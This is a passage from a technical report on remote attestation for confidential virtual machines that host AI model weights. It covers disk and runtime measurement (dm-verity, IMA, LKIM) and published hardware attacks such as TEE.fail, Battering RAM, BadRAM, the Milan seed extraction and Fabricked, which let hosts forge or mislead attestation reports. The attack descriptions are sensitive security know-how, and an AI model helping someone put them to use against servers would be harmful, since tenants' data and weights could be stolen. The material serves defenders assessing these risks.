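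| Takes over the kernel and turns the logging off | Passes | Earlier entries remain, but later programs leave no trace |

A machine can also change after the tenant has checked it, even without a break-in. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full Trust Alchemist* that services often apply firewall rules and kernel hardening after boot, so the launch measurement doesn't cover them. On a Kubernetes cluster, an administrator's tool can add a container beside the tenant's own.

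### Four levels of attestation

The four levels that Scopelliti and colleagues used to compare the clouds cover the components below, with each level adding to the one before.

| Level | Components the tenant verifies |
|---|---|
| 1: hardware | The processor, its microcode and its security firmware |
| 2: firmware | The virtual firmware, memory layout and initial register values |
| 3: kernel | The bootloader, if there is one, and the kernel with its temporary file system and command line |
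| 4: system | The main disk, with the operating system, libraries and applications |

Thijsman and colleagues use the same scale but count microcode updates at level 2, so a tenant who reads "level 2" in a product description should ask which components it covers.

In principle, the hypervisor could load the whole system into memory at launch, and the secure processor could measure all of it. Scopelliti and colleagues consider this impractical because measuring and encrypting even moderately large images makes start-up far too slow. Clouds therefore measure a small first stage in hardware and have each stage measure the next.

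Level 4 still describes the software as it was when the machine loaded it. Scopelliti and colleagues compare a machine that passes at this level to a dedicated server that the tenant trusts. The tenant knows what it installed but still has to keep intruders out.

### Checking the disk block by block

A tenant can extend the launch digest to a whole disk with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks data as the machine reads it:

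1. When the tenant builds the image, a tool divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4 kilobytes, and hashes each one.
2. The tool packs these hashes into new blocks and hashes those, and repeats this until a single root hash remains.
3. The tenant puts the root hash on the kernel's command line. With measured direct boot, the launch digest covers the command line and therefore the root hash.
4. Whenever the machine reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the stored hashes, up to the root. If they don't match, the read fails.

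A 16-gigabyte disk has 4,194,304 such blocks. One block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the layers of hashes take up 32,768 blocks, then 256, then 2, then 1. The kernel needs at most four hash blocks to check any one block of the disk, and the launch digest has to cover only the 32-byte root hash.

This protection continues after start-up. If the provider alters a block on the disk at 09:10, the machine detects the change when it next reads that block from the disk. But the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes the feature as read-only, so a machine that has to save data needs another disk. For writable disks, Linux has a related feature, dm-integrity, which can protect each sector with a keyed checksum. The machine then needs a secret key during start-up, which the tenant should release only after checking the kernel.

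The kernel does the checking, and a modified kernel could accept any block. The tenant therefore has to verify the measurements of both the kernel and its command line. *Kettle* notes that a boot parameter can disable security features or choose a different first program without changing the kernel file.

### Registers that software can only extend

A root hash suits files that the tenant knows in advance. For events that happen later, the machine needs a record that an intruder can't rewrite. Intel's run-time registers and a vTPM's registers both provide one.

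A TPM has 24 of these registers, according to Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*. As with Intel's, software can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists the measurements. The verifier checks the log by repeating the calculation from the first entry and comparing the result with the signed register value.

A toy version shows why an intruder can't simply delete an entry. Let the new value be (10 × old value + measurement) mod 97, starting from 0. The machine measures two approved programs as 12 and 30, which gives 12 and then 53. It then measures the attacker's program as 45, which gives 90. If the attacker deletes the last entry from the log, the verifier calculates 53, but the signed value is 90. (In the toy version, the attacker could extend the register by a further 26 to bring it back to 53. With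 a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a number.)

The register protects a measurement only after software has recorded it. During start-up, the firmware records a hash of the bootloader or kernel before running it, and each later stage does the same for what it loads. If any of them records a false hash, as Google's closed firmware could, the register will preserve the false hash. The tenant can rely on an entry only if it has verified the software that made the entry and every earlier stage, back to a component that the hardware measured.

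A vTPM is also software, so the same applies to it. If it runs at privilege level 0 inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, the launch digest covers it, and the tenant can use the report data to verify the key that signs the vTPM's registers. The tenant can't verify the vTPM this way if it runs in the provider's hypervisor, as it does on some clouds.

### Linux's log of executed files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the Linux kernel, continues the record after start-up. When a program starts or loads a shared library, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends TPM register 10 (*TPM-Attest*, 2026). IMA can also refuse to open a file whose hash or signature is wrong, a function called appraisal.

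According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, a verifier can use the log to detect unapproved programs, outdated versions of approved ones and files with unexpected names. Appraisal ignores file names, so if an attacker gives the command that moves files the name of the one that deletes them, the file still passes, but the log shows the new name. IMA also records a violation if one program opens a file for writing while another is reading it, since the contents may change after the measurement.

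The final value of register 10 is of little use as a reference value. *PRA-TLS* (2026) points out that measuring the same programs in a different order produces a different value, and programs on a busy server rarely start in the same order. The verifier therefore has to check every entry in the log against a list of approved files. The company has to add new files to this list before it installs an update, or the update will look like a break-in.

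IMA measures only what its policy covers. Policies often miss scripts, because an approved interpreter such as Python reads them as ordinary data. A company whose serving software is written in Python should make sure that its policy covers them.

IMA also applies one policy and keeps one log for the whole virtual machine, which is a problem when several tenants share it. Galanou and colleagues' system lets each tenant specify what to record about its own programs. It does this with small programs that run inside the kernel. The launch measurement covers these small programs and the recorder that manages them.

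### Checking the kernel

IMA is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel also controls IMA. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that a corrupted kernel can turn IMA off.

The researchers' system, which filters messages between two networks, also uses a tool called LKIM to check the running kernel. LKIM examines the kernel's code in memory, along with the tables and pointers that determine which code runs next. An attacker may enter through an unknown bug, but usually has to change one of these to stay in control. When the researchers loaded a malicious module into the kernel, LKIM detected it at the next measurement. Attestation slowed the system by about 1.3% in total.

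The system measures the kernel shortly before the applications, because a corrupted kernel could falsify their measurements. An attacker who can take over the kernel and restore it between checks may still escape detection.

A more basic weakness is that LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking, and that same kernel uses IMA to confirm that LKIM is the genuine program. An attacker who turns IMA off could replace LKIM with a program that always reports a healthy kernel. Thomas and colleagues exclude attackers who tailor their methods to the attestation system from their threat model, which is a serious limitation for a company whose weights are valuable enough to justify a targeted attack.

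They suggest using AMD's privilege levels to protect LKIM from the kernel it checks. The kernel would run at level 2 and LKIM at level 3, which has less privilege. LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and software at level 0 would keep the kernel out of LKIM's memory. They haven't built this version.

In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) built a different system for AMD processors, with a monitor at level 0. Before starting a program, loading a library or making existing memory executable, the kernel sends the monitor a request. The monitor hashes the contents, allows or refuses the request, and records the decision in a log that a vTPM protects. An intruder without control of the kernel can't alter the decision or the log. But the kernel still has to detect each event and forward it, so an attacker who has taken over the kernel may be able to skip the request.

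### Which program built the report?

After the break-in at 09:10, the attacker could also run a small program that requests a passing report with the attacker's own public key in it. The key server might then encrypt its next reply with that key, so the attacker could read it.

*Binding Application-Layer Provenance to CPU-rooted Attestation*, by Ishikura, Chikara and colleagues, addresses this problem. It is in the programme of the *First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT* (HAP '26). Suzaki, who compared four clouds in the FOSDEM talk, is a co-author.

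The paper identifies two gaps in the usual combination of a processor report, a vTPM and IMA. First, nothing ties the machine's keys and report data to the boot measurements. A tenant can find both the vTPM's registers and the processor's report valid without knowing whether the key in the report belongs to the system that the registers describe. Second, the tenant can't tell which program put the report data together.

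The proposed fix adds a small certificate authority to the kernel, called a pseudo-CA, to vouch for the key of an approved attestation program, the agent. The exchange then works as follows:

1. The machine assembles a bundle of evidence. It contains the tenant's nonce, the boot parameters, the public keys of the pseudo-CA and the agent, their signatures, the IMA log, the vTPM's register values and the launch measurement.
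2. It puts a hash of the whole bundle in the report data, and the processor signs the report.
3. The tenant recomputes the hash, compares it with the report data and checks the contents of the bundle.

Swapping in an item from a different machine now changes the hash, but an attacker's program could generate its own pseudo-CA key and build a consistent bundle around it. The tenant therefore has to confirm that the pseudo-CA key belongs to the measured kernel, so verifying the agent depends on verifying the boot measurements. The design also works only if the kernel and the agent are intact when the report is made. If an attacker takes over the agent's memory, the evidence will still correctly name the approved agent, but the attacker will choose what the agent signs.

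### Repeating the check

A company can request evidence regularly instead of once. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, each machine attests again about every 72 minutes and includes new GPU evidence, which can show that a GPU has stopped passing its own check. Repeated attestation still can't detect the 09:10 break-in if the processor's measurements cover only the firmware, kernel and start-up files, because those haven't changed.

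With run-time measurements, the interval between checks matters. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested an attestation tool called Keylime on ordinary servers with IMA. In the test, one server ran a script that wasn't on the approved list. Keylime detected the violation in under a second, and the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to that server about three seconds after it occurred.

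A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An attacker with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in 112 seconds, but would get less than 4 gigabytes in three seconds. If checks were 72 minutes apart, an attacker who broke in ten minutes after one would have 62 minutes before the next, enough to copy the whole model many times. Checks that far apart could still limit the theft of later users' prompts. To protect the weights, the company needs checks every few seconds and a way to cut the connection from outside the compromised machine.

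#### Keys that expire

Short-lived keys limit the damage from an undetected break-in. Thomas and colleagues outline a design in which a machine generates a new signing key during each attestation. If the machine passes, the verifier issues a short-lived certificate for that key. An attacker who copies the key and then loses access to the machine can impersonate it only until the certificate expires.

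An attacker who stays inside the machine can wait for it to pass attestation again and copy the next key too. Expiry also doesn't protect data the attacker has already copied. The same limit applies to the expiring permission in OPAQUE's manifest to use weights.

#### Locked-down images

A company can also build the image without the tools an intruder or administrator would use to change the machine. A locked-down image has no remote login, no tool for installing packages, and a read-only system disk. Kettle's build machines follow part of this approach by using an image with only what Kettle and the builds need. Engineers make each change by building a new image and starting a new machine, so every planned change produces a new launch digest for the verifier to check.

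Removing logins and most tools from the machine blocks some attacks, though it doesn't detect them. An attacker with a stolen administrator password can't use it to log in, and one who gets in another way finds few tools. The list of approved files is also shorter, so an unfamiliar entry in the IMA log is more likely to indicate a problem. The drawback is that engineers can't log in to investigate a fault, so they have to decide in advance what the machine will report about itself.

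Restarting the machine regularly from the same image removes an attacker whose code is only in memory. But the bug that let the attacker in is still in the image, so the same attack will work again after the restart.

### Attacks that change no file

Suppose the attacker at 09:10 uses the malformed request to overwrite part of the serving program's memory, without running a new program. The serving program then begins to send its weights to an outside address, using code it already contains. The disk is unchanged, so dm-verity detects nothing wrong. IMA measured the program's file when the program started and does not measure it again because the file has not changed. LKIM finds the kernel intact. Every repeated check passes, and the machine keeps receiving new keys.

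According to its documentation, IMA does not cover changes to memory after a file is first accessed. Running the program inside a TEE doesn't stop a malformed request from making such changes, since the request arrives through a connection the program is supposed to accept.

Thomas and colleagues describe two defences. A checker can inspect the running program's memory and confirm that its state is one the source code allows, but each program needs a checker designed for it. It is usually easier to handle each input in a new process that exits afterwards. A malicious input may then corrupt the process that reads it, but not the one that reads the next input.

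A model server can use the second defence only in part, because loading 140 gigabytes of weights for every request would be far too slow. The company could instead parse each request in a short-lived process that can't read the weights, and pass a simple, checked list of numbers to the process that holds them. A memory-safe programming language would also rule out many of these bugs. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would make the weights harder to send out, unless the attacker has also taken over whatever does the blocking.

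*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a way to keep measuring a program after an attacker has taken it over. The measuring code and its records sit in a protected part of the program's own memory, where a feature of Arm processors stops the rest of the program from changing them. The developer has to build the measuring code into the program, and a check at load time confirms that nobody has removed it. A tenant on AMD or Intel processors would need a different mechanism to protect that memory.

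## Can a report be forged?

A verifier cannot inspect the processor directly. It receives a file of about a kilobyte and accepts the contents because only a genuine processor should have the key that signed them. Anyone else who gets that key can forge a report with any contents.

The company with the AI model rejected three of its four sample reports, for an unknown measurement, old firmware and a wrong nonce. An attacker with a signing key could correct those fields, clear the debug bit, put the hash of their own public key in the report data and sign the report again. The report would pass every check, and the attacker would get the key to the weights without a confidential virtual machine. Tying the report to the TLS connection wouldn't help, because the attacker would be signing a report about their own connection.

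The chip maker's certificate usually ties a signing key to one chip, so every report forged with a stolen key traces back to the chip the key came from, but this helps only if someone discovers the theft.

A malicious host can also get a false report without stealing a key, by making a genuine processor sign one that doesn't match the machine. Researchers have demonstrated both methods on server chips that clouds use for confidential computing.

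### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5, the type of memory in recent machines (*TEE.fail*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). They recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a provider has both.

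The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before writing it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and the encrypted forms are 8f2c and 41d7. An observer with the recorded traffic can see when an answer repeats, even without the encryption key. Once the observer learns what one of the forms means, they can recognise that answer every time.

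Intel's older design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB. A model owner couldn't have used the older design for a large model anyway, since the weights take up far more than 512 MB.

The researchers used the traffic to recover an Intel server's PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys in both SGX and TDX. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for machines with no protection. Intel's system rated the server "UpToDate", its highest status, so a minimum-version rule wouldn't have excluded it.

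*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged quote that contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. A verifier that compared the measurements with its own reference values would have rejected the quote, but the researchers who forged it could just as easily have entered the right measurements.

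#### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

Chuang and colleagues then tested the forged evidence on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They combined the forged evidence with a report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer. They ran two applications without any TEE, one of them a front end for a language model, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The GPU's report was accurate, but it described a GPU that the applications weren't using. The usual safeguard is a processor report that covers the GPU's report. This safeguard depends on the measured software, which may not be running if the processor's report is forged. A stolen Intel key therefore makes the GPU's evidence unreliable too, even though nobody has broken into the GPU.

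The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX enclaves. They took a secret key directly from an enclave's memory, without attacking the attestation keys, and used it to get the master key that the whole network shares. A model owner would be exposed to the same kind of attack even if they could detect every forged report, because the key that decrypts the weights has to be in the memory of the machine that uses it.

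#### What the researchers showed on AMD

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The processor had AMD's newer protection that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This stops software from reading the encrypted data, but equipment attached to the memory can still record it.

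The TEE.fail researchers don't report extracting AMD's attestation key or forging an AMD report. This is probably because AMD's secure processor can keep its keys in its own internal memory instead of the server's memory modules. A summary in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it says TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers.

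An attacker who copies a machine's TLS signing key in this way can still use it with a genuine AMD report to carry out the relay attack on attested TLS.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and BadRAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had disclosed a month earlier and that worked only with older DDR4 memory. Both attacks use equipment that only records memory traffic. Battering RAM and BadRAM instead create aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same memory cell. The processor may restrict access to only one of them, so the host can reach protected memory through the other.

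The vendors' responses in the table come from Intel (2025), AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. The description of the effects on attestation also draws on Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and on a dissertation by Wilke, one of the researchers who found BadRAM.

| Attack | Access needed | Chips affected | Effect on attestation | Vendor response |
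|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access; equipment under $1,000 | Intel servers with SGX and DDR4 memory | Exposes the key that signs SGX quotes, so an attacker can forge them | Intel considers it outside the design and issued no CVE |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access; equipment under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Can expose SGX attestation keys; on AMD, can alter a virtual machine after its launch measurement | Neither company planned a fix; Intel points to an integrity mode on newer chips |
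| BadRAM (2024) | Brief physical access to the memory modules, or administrator access alone if the modules are unlocked | AMD's Milan and Genoa generations | Lets an attacker forge SEV-SNP reports | AMD released firmware that checks for aliases, and added the result to its reports |

AMD gave BadRAM a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, or "medium", but Wilke writes that BadRAM undermined all trust in SEV-SNP. The score depends partly on how much access an attacker needs, which is sensible for a company deciding how quickly to patch its own servers. A tenant that sends secrets because it trusts a report has more reason to accept Wilke's assessment.

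BadRAM didn't work on Intel's SGX and TDX because they already check for aliases when a machine starts. Battering RAM gets around such a check because its equipment behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses later, its makers said in remarks quoted by The Hacker News (2025). According to KU Leuven, where some of them work, data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

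### The seed in AMD's Milan chips

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the fused seed from which a Milan processor derives its signing key. Milan is the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Another group extracted seeds from AMD chips in 2021 by disturbing their voltage, but that required opening the server.

The seed matters because AMD uses it to keep old firmware from posing as new. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. The seed itself corresponds to version 255, and the chip hashes it once for each step down:

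value for version *n* − 1 = hash(value for version *n*)

A toy chip with four versions can use squaring mod 97 in place of the hash. Its seed, 20, is the value for version 4. Squaring 20 gives 400, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 97, so the value for version 3 is 12. Squaring 12 gives 144, which leaves 47 for version 2, and squaring 47 gives 2,209, which leaves 75 for version 1.

Firmware version 2 receives 47. It can calculate 75 but shouldn't be able to find 12. With numbers this small, anyone can find it by trial and error, but nobody knows how to reverse the real hash. An attacker who takes over version 2 can therefore sign only reports that show version 2 or lower, so a tenant that requires version 3 is safe. Someone who learns 20 can calculate every value. The real chip repeats this process for each layer of firmware.

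#### Two flaws

On Milan, AMD signed the secure processor's firmware in encrypted form, and the decrypted code was not checked separately. This let Shen and Qin run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021. Starting with the MilanPI 1.0.0.3 package, it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number.

However, the code that loads this firmware is built into the chip. AMD can't change that code, and it still accepts old firmware versions, so whoever controls the server can reinstall one. This would be tolerable if old firmware could produce only old keys, as AMD intended.

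But Shen and Qin found another flaw. Milan prevents the secure processor's firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them, and they used this to work out the seed. They could then sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

#### AMD's answer

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers the flaw in the firmware signature. It states that AMD mitigated the attack in 2021 and that the attack isn't possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the flaw in the fuses, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker has to exploit the older flaw first.

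This would work if a tenant could be sure that its server had never run the old firmware. A provider, or an intruder with enough control of the server, could install the old version, extract the seed and reinstall the new one. They could keep forging reports long afterwards, from any computer, because the chip's seed never changes.

So a Milan report that shows updated firmware doesn't prove that the firmware was updated, because a forger can fill in the version number and produce a signature that matches it. Asad and colleagues, who otherwise treat AMD's versioned key as good evidence of the firmware on a server, also accept that reports forged through the Milan attack can show any version.

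The affected server chips are AMD's EPYC 7003 series, known as Milan. Some Threadripper PRO workstation chips share the signature flaw but don't have the versioned key. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the method the researchers used to run their own code. It is less clear whether the fuses in Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have the same weakness, since Shen and Qin demonstrate it only on Milan.

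Using a VLEK, the key that AMD supplies for a provider's whole fleet, may not prevent forgery. Shen and Qin explain that the VLEK reaches each server through a channel that depends on the chip's own key. A thief with the seed of one Milan server might therefore recover the VLEK that many of the provider's Milan servers share.

Tenants can protect themselves by refusing all reports from Milan servers. A verifier that doesn't store the root certificate for the Milan generation will reject every report signed with a Milan key. It will reject genuine ones too, so the tenant may have to pay for newer machines or wait for them.

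### Genuine signatures on false reports

Several attacks published in 2026 work without extracting the signing key from the chip. The best example for attestation is Fabricked, which Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe in *FABRICKED*. A malicious host misdirects the secure processor's memory traffic during start-up. The host can then read and change a tenant's memory, turn on debugging unnoticed and forge reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time and needs no physical access.

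Other findings from the same year affect the protection that a report is supposed to confirm:

- In Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, a hypervisor tricks the secure processor into writing values that the attacker controls.
- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, undermine SEV-SNP's integrity protection on servers whose cores run two threads at once.
- Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises an AMD bulletin about hypervisors that can make the secure processor work with out-of-date memory contents.
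- A bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a flaw that might let an administrator of the server run code on the secure processor.

An older attack, BadAML, can make a genuine report misleading even when its measurement is correct. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the operating system's kernel runs. If the launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, a malicious host can use them to insert code into the kernel, and the report will still show the approved software. Ritual's engineer writes that Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware, and that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for its tables.

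These attacks are a problem because a rogue administrator or a remote intruder may well control the hypervisor, and those are the attackers confidential computing should help most against. Unlike the flaws behind the memory attacks, most of these are in firmware or microcode that AMD can replace. Shen and Qin write that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for several of them, including Fabricked and StackWarp.

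### Are physical attacks the tenant's problem?

AMD and Intel both say that their designs don't cover attacks like TEE.fail. According to a presentation by AMD's Singh, AMD's protection covers "offline" physical attacks, such as a thief removing memory modules and trying to read what remains on them. It doesn't cover attacks using equipment attached to a running server, so AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail.

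Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel had written in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not prevent them from changing data or replaying old data. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel adds that relying parties should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

The vendors did publish these limits before the attacks. But the provider owns the server, so a guarantee that excludes physical attacks does little for a tenant who wants protection from the provider. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." This objection is fair for a model owner worried about the provider as a company. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise users of TEEs to make sure that they trust their cloud.

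The vendors' position is more reasonable when the attacker is a dishonest employee. The engineer from Ritual describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and says that Amazon and Microsoft have comparable security. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it in a running server and retrieve the data, and other people would probably notice. The engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once the attacker is at the server. Most of the protection therefore comes from the guards and locks, which a tenant cannot check from a report.

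A provider's guards can't protect a tenant from keys stolen elsewhere. An attacker can buy an Intel server, extract its key at home and forge a report that the server is running the company's software. If the company's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will accept this one. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but doesn't have to enter the provider's building. This is a more serious problem for the company than an attack on the server it rents, and the provider's good behaviour doesn't solve it, so the key server also has to check whose machine it is dealing with.

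When a model runs on the customer's own premises, the customer also has physical access to the server. A model owner that thinks its customer might steal valuable weights shouldn't release them to that server based on an attestation report alone.

#### Where the vendors make exceptions

AMD has released fixes for some attacks that require physical access. It patched BadRAM, which usually requires such access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that needs physical access and could let someone run code on the secure processor. AMD says this attack falls outside its threat model, but it released fixes for the Milan, Genoa and Turin generations as an additional defence.

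The boundary therefore seems to depend partly on what AMD can repair. This is reasonable engineering, but a tenant can't tell from "out of scope" whether a fix exists and has to read the individual bulletin to find out.

### What a tenant can still check

The table shows which defences work against a host that uses each attack.

| Attack | Minimum firmware version | Memory check in AMD's report | Revocation |
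|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Works, after AMD's update | Works | Not needed for a patched server |
| Battering RAM | Doesn't work | Doesn't work, because the aliases appear later | Works only against a key known to be stolen |
| TEE.fail on Intel | Doesn't work | Not applicable | Works only if somebody identifies the stolen key |
| Milan seed theft | Doesn't work, because the forger chooses the version | Doesn't work, because the forger fills in the result | Works only if somebody identifies the chip |
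| Fabricked | Works, after AMD's update | Doesn't work | Not needed for a patched server |

#### Minimum versions

Requiring recent firmware is still worthwhile because providers don't always install updates promptly. The tenant should raise the minimum version it accepts after each relevant bulletin. For example, AMD fixed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, and a confidential virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the fix is active. The report is good evidence in this case because the attacker doesn't have a key for the newer version.

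#### The memory check

AMD added an alias check against BadRAM. Bit 5 of the report's platform information is 1 if the check found no aliases. The bit resets to 0 at each restart, so an old result can't carry over. A verifier that ignores the bit may accept a server where the check never ran.

AMD lists the same bit next to the fixes in its August 2026 bulletin. On Milan, the update didn't change the bootloader's version number, so a tenant can't use that number to tell whether the provider has installed the update. The tenant may not be able to tell from the bit either, because it already showed the result of the 2024 check. A careful tenant would ask the provider which firmware package the server runs, but would have to trust the answer.

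Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional integrity mode for memory encryption, which Intel recommends as a defence against alias attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode doesn't remove the weakness behind TEE.fail, because that attack's equipment only has to read memory traffic. Intel lists fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by TEE.fail.

#### Revocation after a theft

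Revocation works well when someone knows which key the attacker has. The chip maker withdraws the certificate, and every verifier that checks the current revocation list then rejects the forgeries. If the attacker has an AMD seed, AMD has to withdraw trust from that chip at every firmware version, because the attacker can calculate the key for any of them. The chip's honest owner can then no longer use it for attestation.

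An attacker who steals a chip's attestation key has no reason to disclose it, and the theft is hard to detect because the forged reports look normal and recording memory traffic doesn't damage the server. The chip maker could revoke every chip of a vulnerable type without knowing which keys were stolen, but for TEE.fail this would include several generations of Intel servers, and tenants with honest providers would lose their service. Chip makers have been slow to take much smaller steps. According to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022.

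A model owner can detect some misuse itself. Its key server has a record of how many machines the company has started, so a request from an extra machine should raise an alarm, even if the report passes every check. The server can also refuse to release the same key twice without an engineer's approval. An attacker who answers in place of an expected machine would still receive the key, but would then have to keep the company from noticing that the real machine never did.

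Chuang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which the tenant accepts reports only from a list of processors it knows to be in a secure place. This works because a forger can't freely choose the chip. A key from the attacker's own server would be useless, since that server wouldn't be on the list. The tenant has to get the list from someone who knows where the processors are, and a provider that attacks a listed processor can still steal its key.

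#### Why an update can't fix memory encryption

Firmware and microcode control much of what a processor does, but a fixed circuit encrypts memory. This circuit has to process all data going to and from the memory modules at full speed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the circuit. The researchers expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

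A stronger design would change the encrypted form each time the processor writes to an address, even if the data stays the same. To decrypt the data later, the processor would need to track a value that changes with each write, such as a counter. It would also need to detect whether someone had restored an old counter along with the old data. These measures use memory and add traffic, and both overheads grow with the amount of memory protected. Chuang and colleagues say that combining such protection with terabytes of memory needs further research.

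Until chip makers sell processors with a design of this kind, a server vulnerable to TEE.fail will stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use. Model owners who sign long contracts for such servers should assume that the attack will get cheaper and easier during the contract, since the equipment already costs less than $1,000 and the method is public.

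## Can a tenant prove whose data centre the machine is in?

A passing report shows that a genuine processor started the approved software, but not who has custody of that processor. The company with the AI model may believe it is releasing its key to a server in Google's data centre when the server is on an attacker's workbench. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer from Ritual, explains that Google publishes the binary of its virtual firmware, so anyone can boot it on their own Intel server. The evidence from that server looks just like evidence from Google's machines, because Google's signature doesn't cover which chips are in its data centres.

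This gap seemed tolerable until the physical attacks of 2025 showed that a server can't reliably keep its owner out. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could run its servers or started to.

People who use a service without renting its machines know even less. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a genomics firm that processes confidential data on a reputable cloud. The firm knows where it rented its servers, but its customers cannot confirm this cryptographically.

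### A signing key for each provider

The VLEK, a signing key that AMD supplies for one provider's servers, already offers some proof of affiliation. The csp_id field in its certificate identifies the provider. AMD encrypts each copy of the key for one chip, so an attacker can't simply load AWS's key into a server at home.

The tenant has to read the csp_id field, though. According to AMD, every VLEK certificate has the same subject name, SEV-VLEK, and all VLEK certificates for one processor generation chain to the same root. A certificate for a different cloud would therefore pass the signature checks too. AWS's published verification steps cover the certificate chain, the firmware versions and the report's signature, but not csp_id.

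A VLEK certificate also doesn't record where the server is. The tenant relies on the provider to load the key only into servers in its own buildings, and on AMD to guard the provider's seed. VLEKs exist only for SEV-SNP. AMD describes them as keys for cloud providers, so a bank probably couldn't get one for its own servers.

### A signed statement about each chip

A server's owner can instead sign a statement that a particular chip belongs to it. Intel calls its version a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The POE links an owner's name, such as "csp.example", to the platform's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a number that also appears in the certificate Intel issues for the platform's PCK. The verifier compares the PIID in the POE with the one in the evidence.

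*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from Intel engineers, specifies that the platform's owner or somebody acting for the owner signs the POE, rather than Intel. The tenant has to obtain the signer's root certificate separately and decide which signers and owners to accept.

A single POE is hard to withdraw. The draft lets an owner revoke the certificates that signed it, but has no revocation list for individual POEs, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider endorses a server in June 2026 and sells it in June 2028, the POE has three years left. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend a factory reset when a server changes hands. The reset gives the server a new PIID, which the old POE doesn't match. But someone who copied the signing key before the reset may be able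 to keep using it with the old certificate and the old POE until one of them expires or is revoked.

Providers have barely started adopting POEs. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced a first version of Intel's tool for extracting platform identifiers, the step before generating signed POEs. Ritual's engineer expects providers to wait because Intel has described a later version that puts the POE inside the quote, and they would then have to replace whatever they had built.

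*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to more kinds of chip. An organisation runs its own certificate authority and issues a certificate containing each chip's identifier. It uses identifiers rather than attestation keys because the keys change with firmware updates, so the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time. The organisation can also publish a revocation list and withdraw a server without waiting for the chip maker.

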